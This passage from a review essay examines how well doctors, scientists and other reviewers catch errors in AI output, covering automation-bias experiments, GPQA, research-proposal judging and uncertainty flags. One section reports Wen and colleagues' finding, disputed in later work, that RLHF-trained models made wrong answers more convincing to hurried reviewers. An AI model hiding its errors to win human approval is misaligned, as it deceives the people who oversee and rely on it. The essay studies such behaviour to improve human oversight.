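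Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice, not with reading alone, so some of the 60-point difference among beginners may be the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes a comparison with reading alone, but with only nine readers. They looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. In some of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 percent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3 percent with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0 to 46.7 percent, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3 percent.

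On this measure, the very experienced readers were no better than the beginners when both worked alone. Their experience made a difference only when the AI made a mistake. However, each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers spent less time looking at these cancers when the AI had not marked them.

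This deference may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If the deference isn't specific to AI, doctors need the knowledge to judge the advice at least as much as they need more scepticism about software.

### Specialists and doctors outside their field

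Years of experience in one specialty only partly predict how someone will review work outside it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested this more directly with 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital. Half were haematologists (specialists in blood diseases), of whom seven were consultants and seven were attendings. The other half were seven attendings from other specialties and seven doctors who had recently finished residency. Each doctor diagnosed five rare blood diseases from real admission records, first alone, then after seeing a list of the ten likeliest diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and finally after reading the model's reasoning.

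Working alone, the haematologists did significantly better than the other doctors. After the doctors saw the list, no significant difference remained among the four groups. The non-specialists had improved, but the haematologists, who started from a high level, had not significantly. A plausible explanation is that AI advice is worth little to someone who already has the same information, as in the theoretical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026). With only seven doctors per group, though, a sizeable gap could have remained without reaching significance.

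The gain largely disappeared when the list left out the correct diagnosis, which Yu and colleagues call a biased response. The odds that a doctor failed to improve were then about 46 times as high, with a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868. Reading the model's reasoning did not help. But Yu and colleagues counted a doctor as improving only if they reached the correct diagnosis, and a list that omits it is unlikely to help anyone reach it. They also grouped doctors who stayed the same with doctors who got worse. The results are good evidence that wrong advice removes the benefit, but much weaker evidence that it makes doctors do worse than they would alone.

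The doctors rated the incorrect lists as less useful, but only after Yu and colleagues had revealed the true diagnosis. The ratings therefore don't show that the doctors had noticed the problem themselves.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), a larger study of skin disease, tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. When a language model explained the AI's diagnosis, lay people's accuracy rose by about 13 percent if the AI was right and fell by about 21 percent if it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, although they were working outside their specialty.

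However, the two groups had different tasks. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians had the harder task of giving a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain what they saw. Medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. The students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did. Zewe also reports that the people who performed worst without AI deferred to it most.

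Surprisingly, primary care physicians resisted wrong advice about skin, while breast imaging specialists followed it. The form of the answer may explain part of this difference. A radiologist has to choose one BI-RADS category, so accepting a wrong suggestion means giving up the right answer. A physician who lists several diseases can add the AI's suggestion and keep their own. The primary care physicians also deferred to the AI at times, and did so more when they saw its answer before forming their own.

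Not every study finds that seniority matters. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), qualified radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study grouped newly qualified radiographers with experienced ones, and everyone viewed the images on personal devices, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

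### Students given misleading explanations

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 111 students who had not yet worked with patients and so had little domain competence to draw on. They randomly assigned the students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones, or none while answering 25 multiple-choice questions about patients from the US medical licensing exam. The misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, and the correct ones did not significantly improve it.

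Deference alone cannot explain both results, because students who copied whatever they read would have gained from correct explanations too. The students may already have known many of the answers that the correct explanations supported, so wrong explanations could do more harm than correct ones could do good. The artificial exam setting may also matter. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a study in which students used AI on hospital wards under experienced supervisors. In that study, students who used AI more went on to report better critical thinking, but the study relied on surveys and did not measure whether they caught errors.

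The misled students' confidence was also no guide to whether their answers were correct. This is a serious problem for any workflow in which a junior reviewer asks a senior colleague only about cases that seem doubtful, because a student who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to ask.

### Training doctors in how AI fails

If domain competence takes years to build, a hospital might hope to protect patients by teaching doctors about AI instead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources, or both. For a randomly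 chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

The doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. These scores average all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among doctors who read the advice, because only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

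Twenty hours of AI training was therefore not enough to prevent the harm. But Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the harm. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial with 60 doctors, has the same limitation because all of them had received AI training.

Such training might have limited value because a doctor who has learned that language models make confident mistakes has reason to suspect all six recommendations. General suspicion only makes the doctor less willing to accept any of them. To pick out the three wrong ones, the doctor needs to know about the diseases.

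Two other studies are consistent with this, but neither settles it. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on the limits of AI before letting them use a chatbot on a case. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their minds without knowing whether the change was for the better. Every student heard the lecture, so again there was no comparison group.

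*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024) compared physicians who did an exercise in judging how far to trust an AI's list of diagnoses with physicians who did not. The physicians who did it were no more accurate, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30 percent. The exercise did not warn them when they trusted the system too much, so a better one might work. Qazi and colleagues have since tested a traffic-light signal on the advice itself with 72 AI-trained physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

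### From planted errors to real ones

Dratsch and colleagues made 30 percent of the test suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of the cases in one group. Sánchez notes that 30 percent is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. With 30 percent of the advice wrong, Dratsch's inexperienced readers would get 61.7 percent of all ratings right and the very experienced ones 71.3 percent. If only 1 percent of the advice were wrong and both groups still responded to each error in the same way, the figures would be 79.1 and 81.9 percent, and the advantage of long experience would shrink from almost ten percentage points to less than three.

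But doctors probably respond differently to errors depending on how often they see them. A doctor who sees a wrong suggestion every few cases has good reason to become suspicious, unlike one who sees one a month. The economic models also predict this. Planting errors at a high rate therefore exaggerates how often doctors go wrong overall, but may understate how likely a doctor is to follow a particular wrong suggestion.

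Planted errors can also fall on different cases from the ones a real AI would get wrong. A real AI may fail on scans that are hard for people too, and a doctor who would have missed the cancer anyway does no worse by following bad advice. A researcher can put a wrong suggestion on an easy scan, which the doctor would probably have read correctly without it. However, human and machine errors only partly overlap. Working alone, the British screening readers found most of the cancers the AI had missed, and Zewe reports that people did much better than AI on skin images with atypical symptoms or unrelated features.

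Some studies avoid these problems by using mistakes the AI actually made. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They could then change their answers after seeing those of an AI system called CORA, which cited passages with its answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 errors and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

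In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6 percent). They did so in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they saw no support. They judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who was already unsure may have been more likely to see support in them. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are small and that their design cannot show that the citations caused physicians to change their answers.

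*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* also used a real system, with inexperienced residents. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1 percent of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5 percent. Counting Hayden's students, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by between 2.5 and 5 to 1 in three quite different groups. Goh and colleagues also found that a real AI increased the share of cancers detected, from 56.9 to 61.6 percent among junior residents and from 55.4 to 64.1 percent among senior residents, with no increase in false alarms. Among four consultants, the share rose from 68.5 to 70.5 percent, which could easily be chance.

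These results are strong evidence that the advice helped on average, particularly for juniors. They show much less about whether the doctors could catch the AI's errors, because a resident who accepted all of a good AI's advice would also become more accurate.

Small samples make the exact figures less certain than the overall pattern. Dratsch's study had only five very experienced readers, and the spread of their scores implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 34 to 57 percent for their accuracy after wrong advice. That whole range is far below the 82.3 percent they achieved after correct advice, and above the inexperienced readers' likely range of about 10 to 29 percent. The interval does not account for the choice of mammograms, and a different set of 12 errors could have given a different result. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite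 explanations* describes a larger experiment, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, which also found that biased AI could mislead clinicians even when it came with explanations.

The use of written cases and test sets is harder to allow for. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and may be more careful because a mistake could injure someone. But the doctor may also be interrupted more often and have less time than the average of 12.5 minutes per case that Qazi's participants had. Nobody knows which of these differences matters most, so it would be a mistake to apply the 45.5 percent figure to a working radiology department.

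The evidence still best supports the general claim that experience reduces the effect of wrong advice but does not remove it. The support is strongest for images, where Dratsch's study and the aneurysm study both found that more experienced readers were less affected. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study showed no effect, but there were too few of them to establish that anyone is immune. For written diagnosis, the experiments show that qualified doctors follow wrong advice, but they provide little evidence about how much seniority helps.

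None of the experiments can fully explain why seniority helps, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to 15 years of practice. Senior doctors may know more, but they may also be more willing to disagree, or remember earlier software that failed them. Zewe reports that people who performed poorly without AI deferred to it most, which suggests that knowledge matters. But the aneurysm readers differed in their response to the AI despite doing equally well alone, which suggests that something besides knowledge is also involved. To find out which doctors can catch its software's errors, a hospital would therefore do better to test them on known errors than to rely on job titles.

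## Experiments with experts and non-experts checking text, code and research

Even the doctors who worked outside their specialty in these experiments had studied medicine. Many reviewers of AI output know far less about its subject. For example, a manager may sign off an engineering report, or a lawyer may approve a summary of medical evidence. Such reviewers usually have internet access and more time than a radiologist, but experiments outside medicine suggest that these advantages only partly make up for missing knowledge.

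### Skilled outsiders with a search engine

For GPQA (2023), Rein and colleagues collected difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry from people with doctoral-level training in those subjects. They gave the questions to other specialists in the same subject and to similarly qualified people from different fields. The outsiders could use anything on the web except AI assistants and spent over half an hour on each question on average. They got 34 percent right, while the specialists got 65 percent. Random guessing among the four options would get 25 percent.

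If people know some answers and guess the rest, a score of 65 percent means they know 53 percent of the answers, and 34 percent means they know 12 percent. By this estimate, intelligent people with a search engine and plenty of time could work out about one answer in eight.

Search helps most when the reviewer already knows what search terms to use. Someone checking a citation can copy the title from the page, but someone checking a claim about a chemical reaction has to recognise which principle the problem depends on before they can look it up, and the question may not mention it. They then have to judge whether the page they found applies to this case, and often have to combine it with several other facts, which a non-expert can get wrong even after finding every fact.

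The gap is probably smaller for ordinary professional work, because the question writers tried to write questions that people with a search engine could not answer. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the specialists' score rises to 74 percent after discounting mistakes they identified themselves, so about nine of the 35 points they lost came mostly from slips rather than a lack of knowledge.

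AI has since overtaken both groups. The best model scored 39 percent when GPQA came out, and OpenAI's o3 reached 87.7 percent in December 2024. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues quote, concluded that leading models match or exceed people on doctoral-level science questions. A specialist who checks such answers is now usually reviewing a model that scores higher on the test than they do.

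A rough calculation shows how this affects review. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 such questions and gets 900 right. A reviewer answers each question alone and rejects the AI's answer whenever it differs from their own. Assume the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and are spread evenly across the three wrong options.

| Reviewer | AI errors caught, out of 100 | Correct answers rejected, out of 900 | d′ |
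|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist (65% right alone) | 88 | 315 | 1.58 |
| Outsider (34% right alone) | 78 | 594 | 0.36 |

The outsider achieves a respectable detection rate only by rejecting about two-thirds of the AI's answers. The specialist is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but 78 percent of the specialist's rejections are mistaken too. Specialists who review a strong AI therefore need a better reason to overrule it than having reached a different answer. They could, for example, look for the step where the two lines of reasoning diverge, which an outsider would find much harder.

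These figures are probably too favourable to both reviewers. Questions the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for people as well, so a reviewer would make more mistakes where the AI needs correcting. But a real reviewer also sees the AI's answer and reasoning, and following a good argument is often easier than producing one, although a bad argument can be easy to accept too.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

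Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. If the raters can't recognise some errors, the model may get better ratings by hiding errors instead of removing them.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with programming problems and questions about long reading passages, both of which a computer can mark. They recruited reviewers through universities and the freelance site Upwork, gave them three to ten minutes per answer, and had them judge output from the same model before and after RLHF. To keep the comparison fair, they measured how often reviewers accepted wrong answers using only the tasks that both versions got wrong.

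After training, the answers convinced more reviewers but were no more often correct. Reviewers' acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent for the reading questions and 18.3 percent for the programs. Their detection rate therefore fell, although their competence had not changed. Detection depends on how the errors look as well as on the reviewer, so a detection rate measured on last year's AI may not apply to this year's.

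Later work casts doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which they argue made the training unrealistic and let the model earn approval unusually easily without doing the task. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a LessWrong post on the same work, they add that they do not dispute the general idea that training on human feedback gives a model incentives to mislead.

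Their criticism applies mainly to how the misleading answers came about. Wen's reviewers accepted more wrong answers from the retrained model, whether ordinary training or a bug had made those answers persuasive. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that a hurried reviewer can be much worse at catching one set of wrong answers than another, but it is weak evidence that normal training makes AI harder to review. It also doesn't show how the same reviewers would have done with an hour per answer, which would be enough time to write and run some tests if the answer were a program.

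### Scientists judging answers about their own papers

A reviewer can hardly know a text better than its author does. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) therefore asked ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, to pick three papers they had written and pose twelve questions about them. An AI system then searched the papers and wrote answers.

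Each scientist spent two hours going through the answers and thinking aloud. They first noted whatever seemed wrong, then went through the answers again with a list of questions about specific types of error, which the researchers had derived from 68 earlier answers. For some of these errors, the table gives the number of scientists who reported them at each stage. The second count seems to include only scientists who had not already reported the error.

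| Error in the AI's answers | Reported unprompted | Reported with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Right general idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

The scientists noticed without help when an answer had misunderstood their work, but almost all of them overlooked invented details, such as a wrong journal or publication date, in citations of their own publications. Only one noticed such an error without the list, and it was a mistake in their own name. With the list, eight more scientists reported invented citation details, according to the results table, although the text names only five of them.

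The scientists were probably reading for meaning. An expert checking whether an explanation of an experiment is right has little reason to look at the page range in the reference. Experts don't normally remember page ranges, so a wrong one doesn't stand out to them the way the preposterous book title in the Deloitte report did to Rudge.

No group read the answers a second time without the list, so some of the improvement may come from rereading. Rereading is unlikely to explain all of it, because the second look added eight scientists for citations but at most two for nearly every other error in both stages. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also counted the scientists who mentioned a type of error, not the share of errors they caught, so someone who noticed one invented reference and missed ten others would count the same as someone who found them all. The study therefore gives no detection rate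 and doesn't show whether the list caused false alarms.

The AI was also weak by current standards. The researchers chose Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model, partly because many institutions with strict security rules need software that runs on their own computers. A current leading model would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, so the number of errors the scientists found is less likely to carry over to better systems than what they looked for without prompting.

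The study's earlier stage also compared domain competence with knowledge of AI. Two scientists and a specialist in language models independently described what was wrong with the 68 answers. Of their 49 different descriptions, 20 came from both the scientists and the AI specialist, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the AI specialist. The AI specialist concentrated on how well the system had extracted information from the text and handled different formats. The scientists focused more on scholarly quality and whether an answer would mislead a reader.

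In one case, the system described how engineers had tested a set of microphones. The AI specialist noted that the answer lacked crucial information. The scientist knew that it omitted the main test, which came before the one described and produced most of the lessons about improving the equipment. A reviewer who knows only that something is missing can send the answer back but cannot correct it. The few people involved had all written the paper, so the results are weak evidence about experts in general, but they suggest that the two kinds of knowledge help reviewers notice different faults.

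### Research proposals without an answer key

In the GPQA and RLHF experiments a correct answer existed, and at Langley the paper's author was in the room. Professionals often review work with neither available, such as a plan whose results will take years to arrive. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. They had a Claude model write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them.

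Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements with a partner. Baig and colleagues then took pairs of proposals and checked how often a researcher preferred the same one as researchers other than their partner. Agreement was 53 percent before the discussions, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance, and 49 percent overall afterwards, so discussion alone did not help.

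Agreement was higher when researchers felt strongly confident, at 59 percent before discussion and 68 percent after it, though the samples were so small that the increase could be due to chance. Confidence was at least somewhat informative here, unlike among the medical students who had read misleading explanations. But strongly confident judgements made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion, so an organisation that relied on them alone would have no usable verdict on most proposals.

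The TASTE benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83 percent. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

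Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so ranking the weaker models would mean little. The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions discouraged this. When the two proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 percent, which is one reason Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

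People also have an advantage on this test, because it defines the right answer as what another person preferred. Nobody carried out the 135 projects to see which ones succeeded. Researchers who trained in similar places may agree because they share good judgement or because they follow the same fashions. The 17-point gap on TASTE is therefore weak evidence that people judge research better than AI does.

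The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues sorted the disagreements with the help of a language model, and each percentage is a share of all disagreements.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work or how future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different views on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
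| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A lack of domain knowledge in the narrow sense explains 9 percent of the disagreements, and careless reading explains almost twice as many. At least 44 percent would probably remain even if both people had read everything carefully, because these disagreements come from different forecasts and priorities. Experience in a field can shape both without bringing people to the same view. If two experts disagree about such a proposal, neither has necessarily missed an error, and nobody can calculate either expert's detection rate without an answer key.

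In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote tasks from 44 occupations and graded the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. Margondai and colleagues point out that agreement among the graders was limited. An employer can test reviewers of such work by planting factual errors, but will learn little about how well they judge quality.

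### Lawyers, programmers and analysts

No experiment as well known as the medical ones plants errors in AI-drafted contracts or programs and compares junior reviewers with senior ones. Wen's programming experiment comes closest, but it was not designed to measure seniority. Seniority may therefore not help lawyers or programmers in the same way that Dratsch and colleagues found it helped radiologists.

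Seniority should matter less when reviewers can easily test the output than when they have to rely on judgement, though this is an untested guess. Programmers can run the code they are checking, so even a junior programmer can discover that it crashes or gives the wrong result for some input. They still need to know which inputs to try, and a security flaw may never show up in ordinary use. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists and read it, but cannot test whether a court would accept the argument.

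Research on intelligence analysts has a similar gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 works on AI for investigations that use publicly available information. Many studies cover collecting and analysing information, but far fewer cover verifying it, and evaluation by human analysts is largely absent. More than twenty studies mention invented content as a concern, but only one of them measured how often a complete system for this work produced it, finding a rate of 4 percent under favourable conditions.

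Palmieri and colleagues nevertheless recommend that AI help with collection and sorting while analysts stay responsible for verification. This may well be sensible, but it gives people the task with the least evidence that they do it well. It also leaves the organisation unable to tell how many errors its analysts should find. If an analyst finds no errors in 100 reports, the AI may have made none, or the analyst may have missed them all.

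Two studies in their review also show that results depend heavily on the form of the test. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91.25 percent on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while 30 human experts averaged 72.24 percent. The other gave language models the work analysts actually do, including sorting incoming material, searching for context and writing a report. None of the models produced acceptable reports on complex cases. Newer models may do better, but the contrast is a reason for caution about GPQA too, because a reviewer who can pick the right option out of four may still miss a false sentence in a long report.

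### Which errors take domain competence to catch

Anyone with the source at hand can find some errors, but others are visible only to someone who knows what the text should have said. Most of the examples in the next table come from Martin-Boyle and colleagues, and the last comes from TASTE.

| Error | Example | What a reviewer needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A source or part of one does not exist | A reference to table 19 in a paper with four tables | The paper or a library catalogue |
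| The answer contradicts itself | A theme "in all three papers" in an answer about four papers | Careful reading |
| A figure differs from the source | Differences of up to 16 percent, where the paper gives 1 to 14 percent | The paper, and enough knowledge to find the right passage |
| A technical term is wrong | "BVI" expanded as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction" | Familiarity with the field, or the original paper |
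| The explanation is plausible but false | A diffractive optic described as working by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion | An understanding of optics |
| The answer leaves out the main point | A list of a method's limitations that omits the most serious one | Close knowledge of the paper or the field |
| The proposal is not worth pursuing | A weak plan for an AI safety project | Domain competence, although experts often disagree |

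Finding the errors at the top takes far more patience than expertise. Lawyers who submit court filings with invented citations usually know how to look up a case, and they or an assistant could have done so in minutes. The Langley scientists mostly overlooked such errors until a list reminded them, so an organisation may do better to have a junior colleague or a program check the references than to hope its most senior expert will notice the errors, and this would also give the expert more time for the substance.

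A reviewer who has confirmed that a cited source exists, as with Carney's article in the Deloitte report, still needs to check whether it supports the claim.

Outsiders have trouble spotting plausible false explanations because every part can look right. Reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion are real optical processes, so a search for any of them would find pages that seem to support the answer. The scientist who caught the mistake knew that diffractive optics work by diffraction, as the name suggests. An outsider might also have noticed the name but would have had less reason to suspect that the list of processes was wrong.

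Some misleading answers contain no false statements. When the same scientist asked how diffractive optics are made, the AI described their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said, "but it's not the question that was asked." Another scientist asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", and the AI's answer did not account for the fact that the system operates only in a crash. A reader who did not know this could have checked every sentence against the paper and still missed the problem.

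Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no sentence for the reviewer to question. When asked about the main limitations of one method, the AI discussed computing time and complexity but left out the exponential growth in combinations that caused them. One of the scientists worried especially about omissions, because people who had not read the paper closely would not know that an answer had skipped an important section.

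## Experiments on marking uncertain claims for the reviewer

The NASA scientists overlooked invented citation details until a list of error types reminded them to check for them. Software can be more specific and mark the individual claims most likely to be wrong. A flag is any mark of this kind, such as a red highlight, a percentage or the words "I'm not sure". Flags can save a reviewer a lot of searching, but they can't mark an omission.

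### How software decides what to flag

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each token it could write next. The simplest flags use these probabilities directly. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each word, turned the average back into a probability, and shaded unlikely words red.

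A low probability often means only that the model could have put the same thing another way. "The trial began" and "the trial started" are equally true, but the model splits the probability between "began" and "started". A model can also give a false word a very high probability. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, found that highlights marking low-probability code often fell on correct keywords such as "class" and "return" and missed an obviously wrong function name.

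Another way to mark uncertain claims is to ask the model how sure it is. Its answers are useful only if they are well calibrated, so that, for example, 70 percent of the claims it marks as 70 percent likely are true. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Two models scored better than the human tester. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

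A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a reviewer decide which claims to check. For example, a model that is right about 90 percent of its claims would be perfectly calibrated if it marked every claim "90 percent".

Software can also put the same question to a model several times and see whether the answers agree. It sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates their semantic entropy:

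H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. H is 0 if ten answers all agree and 1 if they split evenly between two meanings, in which case the software flags the claim. This method takes more computation than reading off probabilities because the model has to write every answer in full.

The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that five identical wrong answers get an entropy of zero, the same as five identical right ones. This is common. Among questions that models had answered with invented content, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that all the repeated answers agreed for 39 percent in one dataset and 99 percent in a set of financial summaries. Word probabilities often still showed some uncertainty in these cases, so combining the two signals helps.

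In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy was the most useful of many signals, but on its own it gave a false answer a worse score than a true one only 59.5 percent of the time; chance would give 50 percent. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, that is a d′ of about 0.34, close to the estimate for outsiders with a search engine on GPQA.

A second model may catch errors that the first makes repeatedly. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) calculates how improbable one model's answer is under a second model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this measure identified errors better than the first model's own uncertainty in 12 of 15 pairs of models.

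But models trained on similar material make similar mistakes. If two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time if they guessed at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much more agreement than that, up to 97 percent for two closely related Llama models. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong GPQA option with high confidence, although it compared only 46 questions. On at least one question, all four models gave the same answer but the answer key differed, so the key may have been wrong.

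The remaining method compares each sentence with a source document and labels the sentence as supported, contradicted or not covered. Unlike the others, it can catch an error that every model makes, provided the document is correct. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), Kamei, Sakata and colleagues used GPT-5 to do this for 605 sentences. GPT-5 flagged all 104 sentences that the source contradicted or did not support, and wrongly flagged 19 of the other 501.

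The result is impressive, but GPT-5 had also generated the text, and the errors were inserted deliberately. Kamei and colleagues cite a much weaker result from 2023 on a different test. Comparing text with a source also can't catch a mistake in the source, and it may not settle what the source implies, as with Carney's article in the Deloitte report.

### What a flag leaves to the reviewer

Suppose an AI report makes 200 claims, of which 20 are false. Software flags 40 claims, and 14 of these are false. The flags therefore have a detection rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 14 percent. One reviewer catches 90 percent of the false claims they check, and another catches only 40 percent. The table shows how many false claims each reviewer would catch on average.

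| Claims checked | False claims among them | Caught by the stronger reviewer | Caught by the weaker reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen at random | 4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| The 40 flagged | 14 | 12.6 | 5.6 |
| All 200 | 20 | 18 | 8 |

When they have time for only 40 checks, both reviewers catch 3.5 times as many errors by following the flags. But the weaker reviewer still catches fewer than half as many as the stronger one, and both miss the six unflagged errors. Even with perfect flags on all 20 false claims, the weaker reviewer would catch only 8, because a flag directs attention to a claim but doesn't supply the knowledge needed to judge it.

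The weaker reviewer could instead reject every flagged claim. This would catch all 14 flagged errors, more than the stronger reviewer does, but would also reject 26 correct claims. The software's flags would then determine the decisions, and the organisation might as well do without the reviewer.

The share of false claims that a reviewer can settle depends partly on what they can look up. Someone who knows nothing about a company can still check a claim about its travel policy if the policy is one click away. Flags should therefore help most where the reviewer can easily find the answer, and the experiments mostly fit this pattern.

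### A traffic light for doctors

In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues posted *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of flags with 72 physicians trained in using language models. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

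Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations, and the others also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, included to remind them that it makes mistakes. The other was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.

According to the trial's registry entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the software averaged the three ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100 percent, and green if it was 100 percent. For example, with a benchmark accuracy of 85 percent and ratings of 95, 90 and 60 percent, the average would be 81.7 percent and the light would be red.

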